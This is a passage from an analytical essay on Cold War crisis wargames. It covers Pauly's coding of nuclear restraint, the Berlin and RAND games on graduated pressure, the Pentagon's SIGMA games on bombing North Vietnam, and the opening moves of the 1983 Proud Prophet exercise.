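Slightly under half of the players worked for the government, and only one worked directly for a president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, ran similar games in the Pentagon, and some of those players were much closer to real decisions. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, names McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, as a player who also took part in crises that could have become nuclear.

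Barringer and Whaley also asked players what they expected to happen in crises taken from the first eight games, and marked what had happened in play. One crisis bears on a question that RAND's games left open, whether players hold back against an enemy without nuclear weapons. In that crisis, North Vietnam invades the South, the South counterattacks successfully, and China enters the war. China did not test a nuclear device until October 1964, yet the American team in the game fought the Chinese with conventional weapons only. Of the 68 people who answered the survey question, 58 expected a real American government to do the same. Another 8, none of whom had played in the game, expected it to use tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield.

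This is weak evidence that conscience held players back. China had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, so an American team could still fear retaliation. The team may also have thought that conventional forces would be enough.

### Pauly's study of twenty-six games

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records of games like these to ask why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on historical cases and opinion surveys, but the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Belfer Center notice for a talk by Pauly). He therefore examined whether people who might advise a president were willing to use them, and how they explained their decisions.

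Pauly collected declassified and unclassified records of 26 American games played from 1958 to 1972, in which the opponents included nuclear and non-nuclear states. The records are useful because the players usually discussed their decisions at length after the game, and someone wrote down what they said. They are also easier to obtain than records of real nuclear planning. Ludvik, citing Pauly's online appendix, reports that the government tended to keep the capabilities of the weapons in a game secret, but not the players' deliberations.

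Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason for not using nuclear weapons: fear of retaliation, lack of military need, concern for reputation, concern about setting a precedent, and moral objection. He borrowed the method from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who had looked for "taboo talk" in the records of real governments. One game could contain several of these reasons, and Ludvik gives the counts.

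| Reason | Games in which players gave it, out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 | 46% |
| No military need | 9 | 35% |
| Damage to reputation | 8 | 31% |
| Morality | 3 | 12% |
| Setting a precedent | 1 | 4% |

Ludvik's count of games for morality is uncertain because he gives three in one place and two in another. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) says that nuclear escalation did not feature in many of the games, and that some players held back because they thought the president opposed using nuclear weapons.

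Fear of retaliation was the only reason recorded in five games. In another, SIGMA I-64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam, players said only that nuclear weapons were not practical. Every other game with a recorded reason had at least two. These figures mean that at most 19 of the 26 games had any of the five reasons. In at least seven, players either gave no reason that fitted Pauly's categories or did not refrain from using nuclear weapons.

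The most common reason American players held back was fear of retaliation. They behaved as deterrence theory says a threatened government should, which is evidence for that part of the theory. But the same fear undermines the American promise to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union overran an ally with conventional forces, because a president who kept that promise would invite retaliation.

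Pauly also found that these officials and experts were much more cautious than undergraduates who took part in similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. The public seems to be less cautious than the officials and experts too. In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by whether it would be militarily effective.

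Ludvik concludes that surveys of the public may be a poor guide to what leaders would do. This seems right, though the comparison does not show why experts were more careful. They may have known more about what the weapons would do, had more experience of military plans going wrong, or cared more about what their colleagues would think of them. The comparison would be more informative if students and officials had played the same scenario under the same rules. MIT did run student games on deterrence, which Roos and Whaley call an "experimental simulation" in *EXDET I*.

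Scholars have argued most about the three games in which players gave moral reasons. Ludvik takes them as evidence against a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong. He argues that if policymakers had held this belief strongly, they would have mentioned it more often. Emery answers, as with the RAND games, that players can make moral choices without using moral language. A strong taboo might also keep anyone from proposing nuclear use, so nobody would need to object. Silence in the records can't settle this for either set of games.

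### Objections to the evidence

Players know that nobody dies in a game, and Ludvik accepts that they might have decided differently in a real crisis. He still thinks Pauly shows that the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions. Pauly quotes John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Schelling and then worked on the Cuban missile crisis, as saying, "This crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are."

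The MIT survey suggests that the lack of real consequences may have made players bolder. Of the 77 who described their involvement, 65 per cent called it extreme or intense. About 32 per cent said they had played more aggressively than they would have expected, and 13 per cent said less. The answers about taking risks were almost the same. If playing a game did make people bolder, real officials would be even more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the players were.

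However, a game leaves out things that could make a real leader less cautious. A president whose troops were dying, or who had just lost a city, might be angry or desperate in a way that no player at Endicott House was. Barringer and Whaley thought that without real penalties, players might take more risks or give weapons less weight in their decisions. The second effect would reduce nuclear use in the games.

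A more serious difficulty is that players' refusal to use nuclear weapons means little if the scenario gave them little reason to use them. Ludvik complains that Pauly's article and appendix describe most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis" for POLEX I. He points out that this crisis might have resembled a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, or Hungary in 1956, when NATO did nothing as Soviet troops put down a revolt.

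MIT's reports suggest the POLEX I crisis was closer to Hungary. One lesson of the game, Bloomfield wrote, was that a crisis on the dividing line between the blocs "does not necessarily lead to hostilities" if the teams behave as their governments probably would. A question in the later survey, apparently about the same game, describes an armed struggle for power inside the Polish Communist Party. In the game, American policy did not aim to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc. Only 5 of the 68 respondents thought a direct clash between Soviet and American forces was likely. The absence of nuclear weapons from POLEX I is therefore hardly evidence of restraint.

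DETEX, another MIT exercise in Pauly's set, is better evidence against the assumption that leaders would use nuclear weapons than several games in which the question hardly arose. It belonged to a series on naval weapons in crises, which Bloomfield (1965) reported on in *DETEX*. A participant said that the designers had tried "to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small tactical nuclear weapons. Even so, the American players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

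None of these games tested every kind of nuclear threat. Officials who were reluctant to use nuclear weapons first in a war over a distant country might still have used them after a nuclear attack on their own cities. A count that combines different scenarios is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would retaliate for such an attack, which is the most basic threat in deterrence.

Control teams could also affect the result. When survey respondents were asked what was unrealistic about the games, 51 per cent of those who answered named the way Control guided events, the most common answer. Organisers had a practical reason to avoid nuclear war. Bloomfield noted that a game could end in its first five minutes if one side had to commit its strategic forces. But he also warned organisers against ruling out military action, because this would restrict the players artificially and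 could destroy much of the game's value.

In POLEX II, by contrast, the umpires pushed the teams toward considering force. Both teams were avoiding a confrontation, but the umpires wanted to study how governments decide whether to use force. They moved the clock forward thirty days overnight and told each team that its position would deteriorate unacceptably unless it at least seriously considered sending in its own forces. The game ended in fighting. One umpire said they had accelerated the crisis, not invented it.

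The survey gives some reason to doubt him. One of its questions is about an armed revolt against the Shah of Iran, which fits Bloomfield's description of POLEX II, a game in which both superpowers intervened. Only 12 of the 68 people who answered thought this likely in reality, and none of the 8 who had played that game did. They apparently attributed the escalation to the umpires. Umpires' pressure to escalate cannot explain restraint, but it shows that control teams could change what happened, and a game's outcome should count for less when they did.

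Ludvik also thinks that roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable, though he does not say that they are all wrong. In EPSILON 72, one of the last games in the set, a participant said that none of his team saw any real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict. He added that nobody could assure them that the war would not escalate, or that they would achieve anything worthwhile if it did. Pauly coded this as fear of retaliation, but Ludvik would also have coded it as a lack of military need. Pauly coded the DETEX remark about bombing as ambiguous, but Ludvik would have coded it as a lack of military need too.

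With those two changes, lack of military need could appear in as many as 11 games, almost as many as fear of retaliation. Morality would still appear rarely. The records therefore support Pauly's broad finding that players talked about consequences much more than about right and wrong, but they do not support a precise ranking of the consequences players feared.

The ranking matters for predictions. Players who see no military use for nuclear weapons might change their minds if they had more accurate weapons or if their conventional forces were losing. Players who fear retaliation would still hold back, unless they thought the new weapons made retaliation less likely. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a later article on why governments have not used nuclear weapons, argues that theoretical problems in recent research, including Pauly's, make the future harder to understand.

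A better test would repeat one scenario many times and change only the weapons. Pauly could not do this with old records, in which the scenario, the players and the umpires all changed from game to game. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) introduced experimental wargames to gather data on whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular tasks are destabilising. Players in such experiments are less senior and argue for less time than those in the Pentagon games, but it is easier to tell which change in the scenario affected their choices.

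### Why planners' scenarios go nuclear

Governments have fought many wars and faced many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, yet planners regularly write scenarios in which someone uses them. Michaels attributes this to the planners wanting to know what to do after a leader has decided to use them. The decision is therefore "assumed rather than contested" in their scenarios. The planners work out which targets to attack and with how many weapons, but spend little time on why a leader would give the order.

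Michaels thinks this matters because governments use these scenarios to justify strategies and buy weapons. One of his examples comes from Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning. In 2015 Kidwai defended Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons by describing an Indian attack with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels replies that Pakistan's large conventional forces could resist such an attack, so its leaders would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons right away. India would also have to occupy a hostile country of 240 million people, which is a good reason not to invade whether or not Pakistan has nuclear weapons.

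Michaels gives three reasons why leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons. The first is fear of nuclear retaliation and the wider use of nuclear weapons that might follow. The second is fear of other penalties, such as sanctions, lost allies and damage to their reputation. The third, which he says scholars have neglected, is that nuclear weapons are useless for most political purposes. This is broader than the lack of military need in Pauly's study, because a nuclear weapon might destroy an armoured column and still do nothing to help a government win over the population of the country it is fighting in.

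He asks planners to explain what would make a future crisis worse than all the earlier ones, or what new factor would change a leader's mind. He notes that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties, and that the Soviet Union collapsed without using them. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who claims that nuclear use is likely, but less reasonable to reject all planning that assumes a leader has already decided to use the weapons, since a hospital can prepare for casualties without predicting why a war would begin.

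The distinction applies to a recent wargame by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, on a war with China over Taiwan. CSIS (2024) cast players as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes or a negotiated settlement. CSIS deliberately left aside how likely nuclear use was and kept political factors to a minimum. The games can show how nuclear weapons might affect a military campaign, but not whether a president would accept a commander's recommendation, which was the sort of decision Bloomfield's teams had to argue over.

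## Whether calibrated moves are understood: the Berlin, RAND and Vietnam games of 1961 to 1964

### Graduated pressure

A president who refuses to start a nuclear war can still try to frighten an adversary with graduated pressure, which means using force, or preparing to use it, in measured steps. Each step is meant to convince the adversary that worse will follow if he persists and that the pressure will stop if he gives way. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something, as opposed to threats meant to deter him from acting.

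The strategy relies on the adversary reading each step as the sender intended. If he sees the threat but not its limit, he may mistake a small step for the start of a major attack. Even if he reads the step correctly, the strategy may fail because he prefers to endure what is coming.

In July 1961, during a standoff with the Soviet Union over West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany, Schelling gave President Kennedy a paper containing an extreme version of this idea. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) recounts that Schelling thought an early threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible enough to deter Moscow. He also saw little use in nuclear weapons for winning a local battle, since the fighting would then either pause or grow into general war. He thought any nuclear strikes should instead serve "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The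 purpose of using one weapon or a hundred would be to influence what Soviet leaders inferred about American intentions, and destroying the target would be incidental. Kennedy read the paper over a weekend, and Bundy noted that it had made a "deep impression" on him.

Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a regional or general war, which would have given them a strong reason to hit back massively. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official in 1961, raised a different objection in a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would reply with twelve. Nitze said that sooner or later somebody would decide that the point was to use his advantages for a first strike. At that rate of doubling, the tenth strike would use 1,536 weapons. This could happen even if neither side misunderstood the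 other, because each could see that the other was replying in proportion and still see an advantage in being the first to go beyond a proportionate reply.

The more steps a government takes, the more likely its adversary is to misread at least one. If the adversary has a 90 per cent chance of reading each step correctly, regardless of how he read the others, he will read five in a row correctly only about 59 per cent of the time. Moving in small steps therefore gives him more chances to misread the message as well as more chances to back down. The two sides can correct some of these mistakes if they can talk, so a game that restricts communication may produce more misreading than a real crisis would.

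### The Berlin games

Schelling soon had a chance to watch officials try to send such messages. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. On 22 August, Nitze invited officials from the White House, the State and Defense Departments and the CIA to spend a long weekend playing out a Berlin crisis (Nitze, 1961, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*). He thought rumours of the game could do serious damage, so he gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". His list of possible players included Bundy, Kissinger, McNaughton and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. Schelling, though by then a Harvard professor, appeared on the list as an observer from RAND.

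Officials played two games that autumn. The archive record in the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) dates the first to 8–11 September, with four moves and two teams of about four players. It places the second at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, from 29 September to 1 October. The first may also have been played there. Nitze's office was still discussing Camp David with the White House when he sent his invitations, but the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider says in a Hoover Institution talk that officials played there less than a month after the Wall went up, which fits only the first game.

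The Pentagon sponsored the Berlin exercises and RAND prepared them. Nitze's paper traces their format to one that Bloomfield, Schelling and the MIT economist Max Millikan had worked out at "MIT/Harvard" the year before, for a game about an invented Middle Eastern crisis that was almost certainly POLEX II. The name "Harvard crisis games" properly refers to that joint design and to Schelling's post at Harvard, not to a series of games held there.

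Each team in the Berlin game had to find the best strategy it could for its government's objectives, and did not have to predict or imitate what that government would do. This made the game closer to a formal model than POLEX II, where the Soviet team had to follow its real government's policy.

Between sessions, Control gave each team a separate account of events, because the two governments would have had different intelligence. After the fourth session, each team received the other's complete record, so the players could compare what they had meant by a move with how their opponents had understood it. In his paper, Nitze said the exercise would give officials experience of judging an enemy's intentions from his behavior and of "conveying intent through actions". He did not expect the game to predict outcomes or test policies. In the 1983 interview, he was harsher, dismissing "all this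 business of sending messages" as "perverse" and blaming academics like Schelling for promoting it.

According to Schneider, the Camp David game ended close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, and both sides thought they had won. This could mean that the signals had worked, since both teams in a mixed-motive game may keep what they care about most. But each side might also have thought it had won because it had misjudged what the other wanted.

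Schelling described the wider run of games in WGBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), filmed for a television history of the nuclear age. He had expected it to be easy to design a crisis that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers of his first game had planned to study decisions at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, because they thought the war would reach it quickly. But after many games, hardly anything had happened there.

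A typical scenario began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops moved in, Berlin was in the middle of the fighting, and the American team had to decide whether to rescue or reinforce a Western garrison of about 12,000. The American team might send a column down the autobahn with orders to remove obstacles and fire only if fired upon. Each team tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. Players considered any shooting between Soviet and American soldiers almost as serious a threshold as using nuclear weapons, so the Soviet team preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops.

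Control fed the teams false information about each other to make them more aggressive, but Schelling told WGBH that this rarely worked. He thought senior American officials were too cautious to do things in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and that they expected the Soviets to be cautious too. He hoped this meant real escalation was "hard to get going".

These results support Schelling's theory less than they might seem to. If players stay calm when Control misleads them, their restraint can't show that they understood the other team's moves. It may only show that officials hold back when they are unsure, which would make a crisis safer but would also weaken the threats that graduated pressure depends on. The players also had an easier task than real governments, because Americans from the same few offices sat on both teams and were likely to interpret a convoy or a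 mobilisation in similar ways. A misunderstanding between two such teams would be strong evidence that signals are hard to read, but a successful exchange is much weaker evidence of how Moscow would have read the same moves.

Schelling recalled two findings about the steps themselves. The first is that speed often mattered more than size. A platoon might be enough to confront the Soviets within 24 hours, but a team that missed that chance needed a company, and after 72 hours something larger still. A planner therefore can't assume in advance that a company will send a stronger message than a platoon, because the effect depends on when the troops arrive.

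The second comes from a game that Americans played with British, French and German participants to test a new procedure. The allies had agreed beforehand on the stages a crisis would pass through and what they would do in each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure's main effect was to make the players argue over which stage they were in rather than what to do next. Some of this may have been bargaining rather than confusion, since a government that disliked the response planned for stage three had reason to insist that the crisis was still in stage two. An adversary who had never seen the plan would have had even more trouble working out which step NATO thought it was taking.

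### RAND's three European exercises

Analysts at RAND escalated much more readily than Schelling's officials. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin 1964) describes three games about invented European crises set between 1966 and 1969. In each, the United States was locally weaker than the Soviet Union, but either side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. For each new game, the designers changed the format to correct faults in the previous one.

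| Exercise | Playing time | How the teams played | Faults that Averch and Lavin found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Flank | Two afternoons | Teams of five planned separately for about an hour, then presented their plans to each other | Too little time to agree on a plan; each team saw the other's intentions; no proper way to negotiate |
| Central Front | Five mornings in one week | Both teams planned in secret at the same time and could send notes through Control | Too little time for research; plans became outdated when Control moved the clock far ahead |
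| South Flank | Alternate mornings over two weeks | Blue and Red took turns; Blue had a political section and a military section | Blue's military section saw Red mainly through other people's reports; its political section got military information too slowly |

In all three crises, Blue wanted to restore the pre-crisis situation and show that it would defend its commitments. The Blue players argued most about escalation. Some favoured "continuous" escalation, in which Blue would do only slightly more at each step. They said this would test Red's intentions at a low level of violence, keep other options open, change Red's interests as little as possible, and give Red more opportunities to back down.

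Others favoured "quantum" escalation, in large jumps. They argued that small steps were predictable and that Red could match them easily because it was stronger locally, whereas a jump would leave Red unable to calculate the risk of going further. This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But at the higher levels Blue would have to convince Red that it was willing to act out of all proportion to its interests. Blue tried some apparently irrational moves, but Red tended to dismiss them as bluff.

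Blue compromised by starting with small steps and switching to large ones if those failed. Red usually replied tit-for-tat, matching each move or doing slightly less. This rule was easy to follow because Red didn't have to predict anything about Blue. It also let Red claim publicly that it was doing only the minimum needed to protect its interests. After a few rounds, Blue decided more small steps would be useless and made a large jump without testing Red's intentions further. Averch and Lavin thought Blue often applied too little pressure at first and too much later.

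Red would have settled for small political gains. It also seemed willing to back away once it saw that Blue would accept very heavy losses, but Blue had trouble making this believable. Blue took Red's matching moves as a sign that nothing would deter Red, so it made the large escalations that Red wanted to avoid. Red was partly to blame, because matching Blue step for step also led Blue to conclude that Red cared about the crisis as much as Blue did.

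Diplomatic notes caused similar trouble. Players tended to read a note that arrived without a military move as a sign of weakness. Averch and Lavin say this reading was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Even a reasonable reading can be mistaken. Suppose, for example, that half of all teams are weak and half are resolute, and that when they act, weak teams send a note without moving troops four times in five and resolute teams do so one time in five. A team that receives only a note should then think the sender 80 per cent likely to be weak, but one such note in five will come from a team that was prepared to fight.

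The reading also reinforced itself, because once players knew that a note alone looked weak, a team that wanted to appear firm had to move its forces too. Stronger signals made a team look more willing to escalate. Any team that tried to calm the crisis or play for time risked appearing to give in. Military moves could mean many things without an explanation, so teams always sent a note with them.

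Averch and Lavin blame much of this on their own rules. Red and Blue could communicate only by formal notes and a "hot line", and Control screened both. Neither side could have an ambassador privately explain a note, or test an offer through an agent it could later disown. Real governments have such channels, and can use them to revise their first impressions and find solutions that need little force. Averch and Lavin don't claim that this always works. They quote Kennedy's view that before the Cuban missile crisis the American and Soviet governments had been "so far out of contact" that each misjudged what the other would do.

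Control, the umpire, also distorted the games by playing every other country while knowing both sides' plans. In the South Flank exercise, Blue heard nothing from an important third country and, because of that silence, made moves it might not otherwise have made. Red learned that the same country was wavering and told Control that Red was ready to yield to Blue's terms. Control then changed the third country's behaviour so that the game could continue. Both teams' conclusions were wrong only because of this change.

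The paper did not attribute all the escalation to the rules. It said that a real crisis would probably develop more slowly, because governments would have more diplomatic options at each stage. It expressed less confidence that a real crisis would stop at a lower level, since both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe. But it also reported that tit-for-tat was more common in the games than in history. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet Union did not respond to American pressure with pressure on Berlin. The paper concluded that crisis games predict poorly and are "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena", though useful for finding hypotheses to test by other means. RAND's staff were still arguing that year about the value of crisis games.

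Averch and Lavin suggested changing the rule so that members of the two teams could meet while Control listened. This would have allowed the comparison between free and restricted communication that Schelling had called for in 1960. RAND's three exercises all restricted communication, so they can't show how much of the misreading came from the restrictions.

The Berlin games suggest that restrictions alone do not produce escalation. Those teams also depended on Control for news of each other, and Control deliberately misled them, yet the officials in Schelling's games stayed cautious. RAND used analysts instead of officials and started Blue at a clear local disadvantage. Either difference could have made its players quicker to escalate.

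### The SIGMA games on bombing North Vietnam

Graduated pressure had its largest real trial in Vietnam. McNaughton, whom Gavin calls Schelling's friend and protégé, planned a bombing campaign as an assistant secretary of defense under President Johnson. The campaign was meant to persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, by sending signals and changing Hanoi's incentives rather than by defeating its army. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on Ellsberg's website, notes that the threats and bombing of 1964 and 1965 closely resembled the models of Schelling and Kahn, and that both theorists quickly recognised the likeness. Schelling wrote in 1966 that a similar campaign against China might need nuclear weapons to show that the United States was serious.

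The Pentagon had already tried the idea in its SIGMA games on Southeast Asia, which ran from 1962 to 1967. It played two in 1964, before the sustained bombing began. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes the first, held on 6–9 April, as a test of proposed American strategies in an escalating war. Three teams of about fifteen people, drawn from the civilian government, the armed services and the intelligence agencies, played two moves. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor*, Bundy (1964) accepted an invitation to take part and named one of his staff, Michael Forrestal, to the Yellow team.

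Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, lists Bundy and McNaughton among the participants in the 1964 games, along with General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Mandel says the games indicated that the bombing would not have much effect, a result that was startling at the time.

Specialists on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government. When Blue began with limited bombing to show American resolve, they sent large numbers of troops into South Vietnam. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found that the games in the series generally followed this pattern, even though the players, rules and scenarios changed. Blue repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up and ended up in a long war. In *games people play*, a Hoover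 Institution talk on the series, Schneider says the first game of 1964 predicted a war lasting years and requiring more than 500,000 American troops.

The North Vietnamese team may have read this signal correctly. A remark from the 1962 game suggests a simpler explanation than a misreading. Red said that its aim was "to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only not to lose. In Ellsberg's example of a threat, the victim lost less by complying than by being punished. If he would lose 12 by complying and only 10 by being punished, he should resist even if he is certain to be punished, so a clearer message would not change his decision.

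The game therefore contradicted the doctrine but not the formal theory of threats. American planners had assumed that bombing would be worse for Hanoi than giving up the war in the South, but the specialists who played Hanoi treated giving up the war as worse.

Some players took the result seriously. Schneider and Ganz report that John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent wargame had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball's claim was too strong, since a game can't demonstrate what bombs will do to a real country. But it was reasonable to ask supporters of the bombing to explain where the game was wrong.

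LeMay complained that the umpires had not judged strategic bombing properly. The objection has some force because the umpires decided how much damage the bombs did, and the specialists decided how much Hanoi would bear. A general who disagreed with both judgements had no reason to change his mind. LeMay also wanted a much heavier campaign, and the failure of limited bombing is not evidence against one.

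One quotation that Schneider and Ganz use to show that bombing was ineffective has a similar weakness. The director of the 1964 game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then inflict with air and commando raids. South Vietnam's forces could do far less damage than the US Air Force, so the remark doesn't show that he expected a full American campaign to fail.

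Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. This objection was weaker than LeMay's, because a government's payoffs include how much punishment it will accept for its aims, and a damage estimate that leaves this out can't predict whether the government will give in. Bundy also criticised the games. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson. McNaughton had earlier praised the realism of Schelling's games. He took part in games that predicted failure, but still planned a graduated campaign.

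### Foresight or a lucky guess

Later events matched the main prediction. The United States began sustained bombing in 1965, North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were there. The Hoover Institution also says the games accurately predicted the dates when the bombing would begin and American marines would land at Da Nang.

The dates are the least impressive part of the match, because many of the players and organisers worked for the government whose decisions they were predicting. Schneider says that the administration was holding back until the presidential election of November 1964 and expected to act afterwards. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that the bombing would start early in 1965. A correct date may therefore reflect the organisers' knowledge of the administration's plans rather than an ability to predict how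 Hanoi would respond to them.

The prediction about Hanoi deserves more credit because it included the reason the bombing would fail, which was that the North would accept the damage and send more men south. It was also unwelcome to several of the most powerful players, so they are unlikely to have steered the game towards it.

Even so, SIGMA's success may not be typical of wargames, because people who look back for a game that came true will naturally find it and may overlook the others. Mandel lists professional games about civil strife in Angola, a pro-Castro government in Venezuela, Chinese infiltration of Burma, and a Soviet invasion of China. The Soviet Union never invaded China, so nobody can say whether that game was right. The same is true of RAND's three European crises.

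The comparison with a lucky guess is still a little unfair, because the SIGMA organisers asked much the same question repeatedly and kept getting the same answer. How much the repetition adds depends on whether the games were independent. Suppose a game predicts failure eight times in ten when bombing is going to fail, and five times in ten when it is going to work. Someone who initially thought failure and success equally likely should raise the probability of failure to about 62 per cent after one prediction of failure, and to about 91 per cent after five independent ones. But if all five games depended on the same specialists' opinion of Hanoi, the last four would add almost nothing.

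The games probably fell between these extremes, since the players changed but the Pentagon ran all of them. Those from 1966 and 1967 are weaker evidence, because by then the players could see how the real bombing was going. The specialists may also have believed before the first move that Hanoi would hold out. In that case the game was useful for bringing their judgement to officials who might otherwise have ignored it, but it did not produce that judgement.

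The five-in-ten figure in the example matters most and is the hardest to check. It is the rate at which such games predict failure when pressure is going to succeed. If that rate is close to ten in ten, SIGMA's warning was weak evidence that pressure would fail. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need records of games that officials played before campaigns of graduated pressure that worked.

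## Whether a limited nuclear war can be stopped: Proud Prophet, 1983

### A small strike meant to end a war

NATO planned to keep using graduated pressure even after the first nuclear explosion, as American planners did with conventional bombs against North Vietnam. Its strategy, set out in the September 1967 document MC 14/3, had three stages. Under direct defence, NATO would try to stop a Soviet attack at the level of fighting the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would turn to deliberate escalation, making the war more violent in controlled steps that could include a few nuclear strikes, until the attacker decided that going on was too dangerous. The last stage, general nuclear response, meant massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities and industry. Jones (2026), in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, quotes the document's description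 of this stage as "both the ultimate deterrent and, if used, the ultimate military response".

The United States had a similar policy for its own long-range forces. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced that the president would have limited nuclear options, meaning small strikes on chosen targets while most of the arsenal stayed in reserve. Earlier American war plans consisted mainly of enormous attacks and gave the president few smaller options.

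According to Jones, both policies relied on the assumption that Soviet leaders would respond to a small strike by stopping and accepting a ceasefire. To see how likely that response had to be, suppose NATO is losing a conventional war and values defeat at −20, a limited nuclear war that ends in a ceasefire at −10, and a general nuclear war at −100. If the chance that the Soviet side stops is p, a limited strike has an expected value of −10p − 100(1 − p). This is better than accepting defeat only if p is greater than 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the threshold will be high whenever general war is far worse than defeat.

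A formal model can give the threshold, but NATO's planners could estimate p only from their judgement of Soviet leaders. Even if p was low, their strategy might still have deterred an attack, because Soviet leaders had as much reason as NATO to fear a war that nobody could stop. The value of p matters most once deterrence has failed and a NATO government has to decide whether to fire.

Some American officials in the early 1980s sounded confident that a country could survive a nuclear war. Playboy's *With Enough Shovels* (1982), a hostile account of the Reagan administration's thinking, reported that the president had approved a secret plan during his first year to develop the capability to win a protracted nuclear war. It quoted Louis Giuffrida, the head of the federal emergency agency, as saying that nuclear war "would be a terrible mess, but it wouldn't be unmanageable". The article partly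 attributed this attitude to more accurate weapons, which made it tempting for planners to think they could strike selected targets much as they would with conventional bombs.

### Schelling's game and its hidden players

Thomas Schelling proposed the game that became Proud Prophet. According to Jones, a retired Pentagon official who now writes on strategy, Schelling had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise during Kennedy's presidency, but Robert McNamara opposed it. Schelling presumably meant something larger than the Berlin games of 1961, which took place. In November 1981 he met Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed a game that would test existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. Weinberger and the chairman would take part themselves.

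The organisers spent a year and a half writing scenarios and rules, running a trial simulation, and holding a separate game on mobilising industry. The main game began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days, spread over seven weeks. More than 200 people took part, or "several hundred" in Jones's account. They came from the armed services, including the Coast Guard, and from the military commands around the world, the CIA and the State Department.

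Jones describes the game as free play. Schelling directed the control team. Blue used MC 14/3 and a modified but realistic version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. Red was made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, who used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

Weinberger and General John Vessey, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly made Blue's most important decisions in secret. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who advised both men, stood in for Weinberger in front of the other players, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for Vessey. Weinberger is said to have feared that the players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would reveal the game to Moscow when tensions were already high. This part of the story depends on the memories of people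 who were there, above all Karber.

If the story is true, Blue's choices are better evidence of how senior officials would act than the choices of the professors and mid-level officials who played in most of the earlier games. But Weinberger would still have been standing in for the president, who would have decided whether to use American nuclear weapons in a real war.

### From Bonn to a general exchange

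Jones compiled the fullest sequence of moves, crediting Karber and the journalist William Langewiesche. The table's last column shows where each step falls in NATO's strategy. The exact placement of each step is an interpretation, because Jones says only that Blue passed through the first two stages before the third.

| Step | What happened | Stage of MC 14/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Soviet side used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to find out who was responsible. | Before the fighting |
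| 2 | NATO forces took up defensive positions along the West German border. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies attacked. NATO held, but its position in the north was weak. | Direct defence |
| 3 | Soviet forces used chemical weapons on NATO air bases, so that fewer aircraft could attack their tanks. | Direct defence |
| 4 | Warsaw Pact forces began to break through. Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. | Deliberate escalation |
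| 5 | The Soviet side replied in kind to stop NATO reinforcements. The front stabilised. | Deliberate escalation |
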